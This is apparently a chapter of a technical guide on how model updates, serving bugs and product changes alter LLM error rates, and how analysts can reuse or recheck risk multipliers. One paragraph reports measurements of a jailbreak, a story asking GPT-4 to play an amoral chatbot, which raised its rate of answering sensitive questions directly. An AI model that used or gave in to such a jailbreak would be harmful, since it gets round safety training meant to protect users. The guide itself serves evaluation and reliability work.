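An update can raise or lower a model's error rate depending on whether the customer's software cleans the output before using it. On 50 easy programming problems, GPT-4's error rate rose from 48% in the March version to 90% in the June version when answers had to run and pass the tests exactly as written. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, despite an instruction to produce only code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's error rate was 30%, while the March version's stayed at 48%.

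An agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia answered 1.2% of questions correctly with the March version and 37.8% with the June version. One reason seems to be that the March version often failed to write its actions in the format the agent software required. The June version worked better in this agent even though it followed many instructions less well.

At least one effect kept its direction from March to June. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 100 sensitive questions with and without a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. This one told a story and asked the model to play an amoral chatbot. It raised the share of questions that GPT-4 answered directly from 21% to 78% in March, and from 5% to 31% in June. The increase shrank from 57 to 26 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates grew from 3.7 to 6.2, because the rate without the jailbreak fell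 by a larger proportion.

The effect of combining conditions can change even when the effect of each condition alone barely does. Between March and June, GPT-4's success with three simple formatting instructions, tested separately, changed by 4% or less. Its success fell by 24% when it had to both remove quotation marks and add a comma after each word, a drop that rechecking each instruction separately would have missed.

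### An update that changed the best prompt

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested four prompts on five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. The models labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or non-toxic. With text-davinci-003, a detailed description of toxicity gave 93.8% accuracy, and a short instruction with two examples gave 93.3%. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which customers had to adopt when OpenAI retired the older model, the prompt with examples was 8.7 points more accurate, at 82.0% against 73.3%. The description had originally led by only five comments in 1,000, so the update mainly separated two prompts that had performed almost equally.

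There is stronger evidence that an update to gpt-3.5-turbo changed the effect of examples without notice to customers who used that undated name. The name pointed first to a version from March 2023 and later to one from June. Adding two examples to the short instruction raised the error rate on the March version from 23.3% to 26.7%, a multiplier of 1.15, but lowered it on the June version from 32.9% to 22.6%, a multiplier of 0.69. Using the detailed description instead of the short instruction lowered the error rate on both versions, with multipliers of 0.36 for March and 0.22 for June.

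These error rates also depend heavily on the mix of cases. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any model with any prompt. With the detailed description, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made 267 errors, of which at least 226 must have been false alarms. A second dataset contained 174 discussions from the software site GitHub, 74 of them toxic. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 lowered average accuracy on these discussions by about 17 points, although it had raised accuracy on the comments by about 12.

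### Which answers change?

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers also change when nobody has updated the model. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, compared with 27% between the two versions.

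Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separated real changes from this noise with the *reliable change index*, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. He published his plan before collecting the data. He then gave 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam, to Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and to Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, ten times each. For each question,

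index = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the ten attempts that the old and new models got right. SEM is each model's standard error of measurement. SD is the standard deviation of these shares over all the questions, and r is their reliability, estimated by comparing one half of the attempts with the other. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama, the two standard errors are 0.058 and 0.062, so the shares have to differ by at least 0.167. This takes a difference of at least two correct answers in ten, since a difference of one could be noise.

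Most questions showed no reliable change (78.7% for Llama and 72.0% for Qwen). Llama's overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but Llama did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%. Qwen's overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with better results on 15.3% of the questions and worse results on 12.7%.

The threshold is too low for questions that a model gets right about half the time. If both models had a true 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would still differ by at least two answers in ten about half the time. The index does not account for this because it uses one error estimate for all questions, including the many that have almost no noise because the models always get them right or always get them wrong. But noise cannot explain most of the changes of at least four answers in ten, which occurred on about 15% of the questions for Llama and 24% for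 Qwen.

Testing each question only once is even less reliable. Cacioli's comparison of single runs of the two Llama models missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable by the index. Part of this disagreement may come from temperature, which was 0 for the single runs and 0.7 for the repeated ones.

The changes also differed by subject and family. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen3 got worse at law and better at the other three. These differences could distort a multiplier. If a company's longest documents are mostly legal, an update that weakens a model's knowledge of law will raise the measured multiplier for long inputs, even if the model handles long inputs as well as before.

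### Can customers predict the new errors?

If customers could tell which answers an update was likely to break, they could check only those. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict *negative flips*, the questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. They studied five updates within model families and the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Their signals included the new model's confidence and several measures of how differently the two models rated the same text. They scored each signal by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen question that wasn't a flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

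On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for the five updates, but only among questions that the old model had got right, which customers usually can't identify. Over all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. Comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and on code, but no signal was best for every task and update. The results for code are uncertain because one of the two code benchmarks had only 10 to 17 flips per update.

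The old model's confidence in an answer is also an unreliable guide to whether the new model will get it right. In Ma and colleagues' toxicity tests, in 64% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the old model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, or about three programming problems out of 164. Rerouting requests fixes some of the new model's errors but also loses some of its correct answers.

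### The same weights on different machines

A released model is a fixed set of numbers (*weights*), but its answers also depend on how the host runs them. Hosts may use different chips, round numbers to a different precision, or store the weights in fewer bits to save memory (*quantisation*). At each step, the software calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one is picked, and that token affects everything after it. Cacioli ran all four of his models in one compressed format and leaves open whether his results for single questions would hold in another.

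Faults in the serving software can have much larger effects. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of several models on Google's TPU chips. The third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

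According to a summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), mismatched numerical precision contributed to the compiler fault. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. The operations could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens also returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). A customer's error rate could therefore depend on how many other requests the chip was handling.

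The routing fault's reach also varied by host. At its peak, it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% through Google's Vertex AI. It affected users unevenly too, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If a wrong server doubled the error rate, the average rate would have risen by 16% in the worst hour, but it would have doubled for a user who stayed on that server. Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

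Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that one of the Sonnet 4 faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September. A researcher who measured the baseline in July and the effect of long inputs in late August could have wrongly attributed some of the resulting decline in quality to input length.

### Changes around the model

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported worse answers in the spring of 2026, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in any session left idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

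The second change introduced a new effect of operating conditions. Between 26 March and 10 April, leaving a session idle made Claude forgetful and repetitive in later answers, though it should have made little difference. A test that used only fresh sessions would have missed this effect.

The instruction about length is a rare case in which the developer isolated a cause. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and found that this instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the effect carried over between the two releases, at least on that evaluation. Customers could not have run this experiment on the full product, and the three changes affected different users at different times, so to them the changes looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

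### What pinning a version secures

Many developers let customers *pin* a dated version of a model, instead of using a name that moves to each new version, so that the developer can't silently replace the model. Pinning would have protected users of gpt-3.5-turbo from the June update that changed the effect of examples. Dated versions also made Chen and colleagues' comparison possible by keeping the March model available for testing after the June one had come out.

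Pinning a model version does not prevent changes to the serving software or to the product around the model. A customer who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 could still have had requests sent to the wrong server. People who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code throughout March 2026 kept the same model but got a lower default effort. Anthropic found that none of the three changes affected its API, so customers who called the model directly, with their own prompts and settings, avoided them.

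Pinned versions also expire. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI kept dated versions for only a few months. Four of the five models in the toxicity study were due for retirement in 2024. Pinning therefore replaces several small, unannounced changes with one larger change on a known date, which gives the customer time to test the old and new models side by side. Customers who run downloaded model weights on their own machines have more control, because they can also keep the precision and the serving software fixed.

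## When a multiplier can be reused, and how to check it

An analyst can reuse a multiplier without measuring it again if whatever determines its size is the same in the old and new models, or differs in a way the analyst can measure and adjust for. Developers rarely disclose enough about training for outsiders to establish either. Analysts can instead predict a range for the new multiplier from its spread among earlier models, but that range is often too wide to be useful. For operating conditions that matter to the total risk, it is usually best to run an anchor set on both models after an update and keep the old multiplier only if the results support it.

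### What transportability requires

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when researchers can apply an effect from an experiment on one population to a second population that they can only observe. They call such an effect *transportable*. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can reweight the Los Angeles results:

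outcome rate with treatment in New York = Σ (rate with treatment at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

The same formula works when a customer moves one model to a new workload. Suppose that long inputs raise a model's error rate from 2% to 4% on questions that need one fact, and from 10% to 40% on questions that need several facts added up. The multiplier for long inputs is then 2.4 in a clinic where 95% of questions need one fact, and 3.7 in a clinic where half do. An analyst who knows the four error rates and each clinic's mix of questions can calculate both multipliers without running the model again. The multiplier doesn't change if the second clinic sends long inputs more often, because an experiment sets the input length.

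Reusing a multiplier is harder when the model changes than when only the tasks change. Pearl and Bareinboim give a formula for the case where a treatment works partly through an intermediate step and the populations differ only in how the treatment affects that step. For tool access, the intermediate step could be whether the model calls a tool. If a new release differs from the old one only in how often it calls a tool, the analyst can measure that rate and combine it with the old error rates with and without a call. But the new release may also call tools on different questions, use the results better or need them less, and any of these would make the calculation wrong.

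The right adjustment for a difference between two populations depends on what caused the difference, so measuring it is not enough. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine researchers who have no record of age but see that language skills differ between Los Angeles and New York. The Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but acquire those skills earlier, but it needs adjusting if the difference in skills reflects a difference in age. The data on skills could look the same in both cases. Similarly, a customer may notice that a new release writes longer answers. If only the style has changed, the effect of a step-by-step instruction may carry over. If the model now works through problems without being told to, the instruction will probably have a smaller effect.

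Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions with a *selection diagram*, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect and a marker on every variable that may be produced by a different mechanism in each population. An unmarked variable is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. If every variable is marked, no effect transfers. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether the populations have enough in common for the effect to transfer.

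An outsider who draws this diagram for two releases has little basis for leaving any marker out. New training data, post-training or network design could affect how the model processes a prompt, whether it calls a tool and how it uses the result. The theory is more useful for narrow changes, such as a new tool description for a pinned model, where the customer knows the weights are the same. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that analysts must know at least roughly where the populations differ to use their method. They also point out that analysts can transfer more findings if they assume that some causes do not interact, but the results for wording and tool use give little support for that assumption.

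Unlike the researchers in New York, AI analysts can usually run the experiment on the new population. Transporting an effect instead saves them money and time.

### Predicting the multiplier for a new model

Analysts who can't explain why multipliers differ can still measure how much they differ. Medical statisticians do this with a *random-effects meta-analysis*, which treats each study's true effect as a draw from a distribution. Here each model takes the place of a study, and the effect is the logarithm of the multiplier, so that halving and doubling the error rate count as equal and opposite changes. The *between-model variance*, τ², is the variance of the true log multipliers.

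Suppose the multipliers of five models are known precisely and are 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Their logarithms average 0.455, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 1.58, and the standard deviation of the logarithms, τ, is 0.464. The standard error of the average logarithm is 0.464 / √5, or 0.208, so the 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean runs from about 0.89 to 2.8.

This interval does not describe what to expect from a sixth model. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* makes the general point that a confidence interval measures how precisely researchers know the average and says nothing about how widely the effects vary. The prediction interval adds the two sources of uncertainty together. In the form given in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, it is

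average log multiplier ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a critical value that is larger when there are fewer models. The square root is 0.508 in this example. With t = 2.78 (four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models), the interval for the new model's multiplier is about 0.38 to 6.5. The published formula uses three degrees of freedom, to allow for uncertainty in τ, and gives 0.31 to 7.9. Even with the narrower interval, a new model with a baseline error rate of 2% could have an error rate from 0.8% to 13% under the condition.

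Testing more models would not narrow the prediction interval much. With 20 models and the same spread, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to 1.3–2.0, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.6 to 4.3 because of real differences between models. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends first trying to explain such differences, for example by splitting the studies into more similar groups, and reporting the prediction interval if that fails.

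An analyst can also use the distribution to calculate probabilities. In the five-model example, a new model has about a one-in-three chance of a multiplier above 2 and about a one-in-five chance of one below 1, which would mean the condition lowers the error rate. These probabilities may be more useful than the interval to someone deciding whether to allow long inputs before testing them.

Real multipliers also contain measurement error, which makes models look more different than they are. The analyst has to subtract the variance this error adds when estimating τ², or the effect will seem to carry over less well than it does. If each of the five log multipliers had a standard error of 0.3, error would account for 0.09 of the observed variance of 0.215, and subtracting it would narrow the prediction interval to about 0.5 to 4.9.

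### Why successive releases are not independent draws

The formula is valid only if the new model's effect is independent of the estimated average. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* expresses this requirement as *exchangeability*, which roughly means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another, so the order of the studies carries no information. Model releases often don't meet this requirement, because their order does carry information about the size of the effect.

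If the five multipliers above came from successive releases in the order listed, each would be larger than the last. A straight line through their logarithms predicts 3.8 for the next release, with an interval of about 2.9 to 4.9. The random-effects estimate from the same five numbers is centred on 1.58, which is far too low if the trend continues. Five releases are rarely enough to tell whether it will. If the trend was a coincidence or the developer changes course, the line's forecast is far too high and its interval is much too narrow.

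Neighbouring releases can also resemble each other without any trend, because the developer reuses data, methods and sometimes the weights themselves. An analyst can represent this by splitting the log multiplier into three parts:

log multiplier = overall average + family difference + release difference

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the family differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the release differences one of 0.2. If the analyst knows a family's average well, the next release in that family should fall within a factor of about 1.5 of that average 95% of the time. A model from an unfamiliar family could differ from the overall average by a factor of 2.4. Estimating the real standard deviations would take several releases from each of several families. Until someone does that, ten models from three families should count as closer to three observations than ten when the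 new model comes from a fourth family.

A developer may also respond to the old measurements. If testers report that a release handles long inputs badly, the developer may train the next one specifically to fix this. A larger effect in the old release would then lead to a smaller one in the new release.

### An average, a spread or only a sign

Some published analyses let an effect vary between models, and others don't. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested whether a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 change their responses when the system prompt describes a neurodivergent user, such as someone with autism or ADHD. Their statistical model gives each AI model its own baseline but estimates one effect of the condition for both. They wanted an average over models, so they left out an *interaction* term, which would let the effect differ by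 model.

They also report one result separately for each model. Compared with no system prompt, the description plus detailed instructions lowered a score for advice to hide neurodivergent traits from 0.56 to 0.31 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.50 for GPT, reductions of 44% and 36%. The reductions are similar, especially in points (0.25 and 0.28), so a shared effect describes these two models reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for predicting a third. Even if both score ratios were exact, a prediction interval for the third model's ratio would run from about 0.12 to 3.0, and the published formula gives no interval for two models because it leaves no degrees of freedom.

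In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) changed the internal activity of 16 open-weight models along a direction associated with truth and measured how this shifted the probability of a correct answer. This intervention is not an operating condition, but the statistical problem is the same. They combined results from 48 model-dataset pairs using a random-effects method, which allows the effect to vary between pairs and estimates that variance. The average standardised effect was 0.44 for their own way of finding the direction and 0.16 for the weakest alternative.

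The error bars are confidence intervals for these averages, so they don't indicate what to expect from a seventeenth model. The 48 pairs also aren't independent, since they come from four families and each model appears three times. Because the effect measure is an absolute value, a model that responded in the opposite direction would raise the average instead of lowering it. Checking whether an effect keeps its sign requires the signed values.

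An effect can also have the same sign in every model but appear to vary widely in size. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and a useless tool described as relieving strain. The models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every tool call. All four models gave lower ratings after using the tool, but the standardised effect ranged from 0.39 for GPT-5.1 to 2.96 for Claude Opus 4.5.

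Much of that range comes from the scale used to measure the effect. The standardised effect is the average change divided by the variation in the ratings, and Opus 4.5's changes varied little. In points, its rating fell by 1.48, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.52 and Grok 4's 1.38. GPT-5.1's fell by only 0.38, but it started at 2.08 on a rating scale that begins at 1, while the others started at 4 or above. As a share of the most it could have fallen, the rating dropped by about 35% for GPT-5.1 and 38% to 51% for the others. These ratings are not error rates, but the same problem can arise with multipliers, so an analyst should check whether an effect is steadier on another scale before concluding that it has not carried over.

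### Four policies for an update

The safest policy is to measure every multiplier again after each update. This requires no assumption about how the new model resembles the old one, but it takes many attempts when errors are rare. Detecting a doubling from a 1% error rate takes 2,300 attempts per condition, so testing eight conditions and a baseline takes about 21,000 attempts per update. That may be practical if a program can mark the answers, but not if doctors have to.

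Results from earlier models can be combined with a new measurement. Suppose a small test of the new model gives a multiplier of 3.0, with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, and earlier models gave the prediction in the five-model example. Weighting the test result and the prediction by their precision gives 2.5. This *partial pooling* reduces noise if the new model belongs to the same population as the earlier ones, but pulls the estimate in the wrong direction if it does not.

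Another policy is to reuse only the sign or the rank of an effect. This takes almost no effort, and it works well for conditions such as typing errors and long inputs, which harm nearly every model tested. But a quantitative risk model requires a number to multiply by, not just a sign, and some signs do change, as the sign of the response to "right?" did. Ranks are even less reliable when two conditions have similar effects.

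Analysts who can't run tests sometimes use the largest multiplier seen so far as an upper bound. This is reasonable for quick screening, because a system that is safe enough even with that multiplier may not need a precise estimate. It is not a true bound, because a new model can exceed it. If six models are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest multiplier, so the sixth has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the first five. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 earlier models. If multipliers are rising as baselines fall, the next release will probably exceed the maximum no matter how many models came before it.

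The policy can also greatly overstate risk when conditions combine. If each maximum is twice the typical multiplier, applying eight of them together gives 256 times the typical risk. A bound on the multiplier also does not limit the error rate unless the analyst measures the new baseline. On MRCR, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller ratio than Opus 4.6 but a much larger shortfall.

The last policy is to test an anchor set and then keep, rescale or re-estimate each multiplier. This takes more work than reusing old numbers, and it can miss a change in any condition that the set leaves out. But it focuses testing on the conditions where an error would matter most, and it gives the customer evidence to show a regulator or an auditor.

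### Running an anchor check

The customer should prepare most of the check before the new release arrives:

1. Choose the conditions that contribute most to the total risk, along with at least one combination of two conditions, since a combined effect can change when the separate ones do not.
2. Draw tasks from real work, keep them out of public view so that they don't enter training data, and prepare each task in every condition. Include several wordings, because one update to Mistral Small broke a single prompt and left its rewordings usable.
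3. Write down the tolerance, meaning how far a multiplier can move before it would alter a decision.
4. Run both releases in the same week, with the same tools and scoring software. Old records are a poor substitute, because the serving software may have changed since. Run the new release at its own default settings and at those closest to the old ones.
5. Divide the new multiplier by the old one and calculate a confidence interval for the result.
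6. Compare the interval with the tolerance, then keep the multiplier, rescale it, re-estimate it or run more tasks.

In the invented example from the start, the old release fails 10% of tasks with short inputs and 20% with long ones, and the new release fails 2% and 10%. The multiplier for long inputs has risen from 2 to 5, a ratio of 2.5. If the customer tolerates a factor of 1.5 in either direction, any ratio from 0.67 to 1.5 is acceptable.

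With 200 tasks per condition, the old release would fail 20 and 40 tasks and the new one 4 and 20. The standard error of the log of the ratio between the two multipliers is the square root of the sum of (1 − p) / (number of failures) over the four error rates p, or about 0.60. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 8, which includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), even though the multiplier has more than doubled. A customer who kept the old value because of this result would greatly underestimate the error rate on long inputs.

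The test fails to find a difference here because four failures are too few to estimate the new baseline precisely. A significance test assumes that nothing has changed unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so a customer who collects less data is more likely to "pass". An *equivalence test* assumes that the multiplier has moved beyond the tolerance, and the customer has to show that it hasn't. To do this, the customer checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within the tolerance, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. With 200 tasks, the 90% interval is 0.9 to 6.7, so the customer has not shown that the old multiplier still holds.

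With 2,000 tasks per condition and the same error rates, the 90% interval is 1.8 to 3.4. The whole interval is above 1.5, so the customer can conclude that the multiplier has changed too much. In a large enough test, even a 5% change in the multiplier would be statistically significant, but the customer could ignore it because it is well within the tolerance.

Demonstrating equivalence takes a lot of data. If the multiplier had stayed at 2 while the baseline fell to 2%, the customer would need about 4,500 tasks per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the new multiplier is within a factor of 1.5 of the old one. A tolerance of a factor of 2 would need about 1,500 tasks, and a factor of 1.25 about 15,000. These figures treat the four sets of results as independent. Using the same tasks throughout usually reduces the number needed, because hard tasks tend to fail in both conditions and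 on both models. A customer who only wants to rule out an increase of more than a factor of 1.5 can use a one-sided test, which needs about 3,200 tasks.

The more conditions a customer checks, the less likely they are all to pass. If the customer has an 80% chance of confirming each of eight unchanged multipliers, and the tests are independent, the chance of confirming all eight is 17%. If a condition fails its equivalence test, the customer should therefore run more tasks for it before concluding that the effect has changed.

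If the multiplier has changed, the customer can check whether the effect stayed the same on another scale. If the odds ratio is still 2.25, as it was for the old release, the SPAR-H correction (with the new baseline as N and the odds ratio as F) predicts an error rate of 4.4% for the new release on long inputs. If long inputs instead turned the same share of otherwise correct answers into errors as before, the rate would be about 13%. The measured rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 8.7% to 11.3% with 2,000 tasks. Both predictions fall outside that interval, so the customer should use the newly measured multiplier of 5 (with an interval of 3.6 to 7).

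If one scale had fitted, the customer could have rescaled the effect and might have tried the same scale on conditions outside the anchor set. The customer should choose the scale before seeing the results, or confirm it on a second condition, because trying several scales will sometimes turn up one that fits by chance.

### What rules require after a change

European and American regulators have both addressed when evidence about an old version still counts for a new one, though neither deals with multipliers. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of the most advanced models. It covers large-scale harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and not a customer's everyday error rate. Signing is voluntary, but developers who follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with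 the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), also from the Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under the Code, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a "negligible margin of error". And the models must have no known differences in areas such as design, abilities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially. The developer must also include a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error and missing information. A model that qualifies needs no independent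 external evaluation for that risk.

This resembles a one-sided equivalence test, but the Code gives no number for "negligible". The test also runs in the opposite direction from what most customers need. Lower scores count as safer because the dangers it covers grow with ability, whereas a hospital would worry if a new model scored lower than its predecessor. Similar benchmark scores also don't show that two models respond similarly to operating conditions, since models that give similar answers can react differently to the same change in a prompt.

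The Code does reflect Pearl and Bareinboim's requirement that analysts know where two populations differ. A model can serve as a reference only if the developer has enough insight into its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes the developer has this insight into its own models, but into other models only if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Few customers could meet that standard for any model they use through an API.

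Developers who sign the European Commission's Code must also set their own *trigger points* for lighter tests, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, computing power per answer, or what the model has access to. They must update their risk report if the grounds for accepting the risk have materially weakened. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and anything that undermines the tests' validity outside the laboratory. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before customers get the change. Developers need not repeat parts of an old assessment that are "still appropriate", but they must judge for themselves which parts those are.

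The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that a manufacturer can submit with an AI-enabled medical device. The plan covers the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one.

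The test methods must include acceptance criteria set in advance. Under the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance, failing to meet them may count as a deviation from the plan, and a significant modification that deviates from the plan likely needs a new submission. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from several sites. An anchor check with a written tolerance and private tasks would fit this structure well. The guidance is not binding, but failing to follow an authorised plan can have legal consequences.

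The plan has to describe specific modifications, which is difficult for a manufacturer whose device relies on another company's language model. The manufacturer can promise to test each new release, but it can't say what the developer will change. Staying on one version of the model would help until the developer retires that version.

Neither set of rules tells a risk analyst how to revise a multiplier, but analysts can write similar triggers into their own risk models:

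| What changed | What to do first |
|---|---|
| The model, whether a new release or another family | Measure the baseline and run the whole anchor set |
| The default reasoning effort | Test step-by-step instructions, tool use and tight output limits |
| The tools, their descriptions or the call format | Count how often the model calls a tool, then measure the error rate with tools |
| The context window or the way the model splits text into tokens | Test long inputs, with length measured in words |
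| The scoring program or judge model | Score the saved outputs of both releases again |
| The mix of tasks | Reweight the error rates for each kind of task |

These triggers only work for changes the customer knows about. Faults in serving software come without notice, so the customer should also run part of the anchor set on a schedule. Comparing 200 tasks with an earlier run of 200 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, but smaller changes would usually go undetected.
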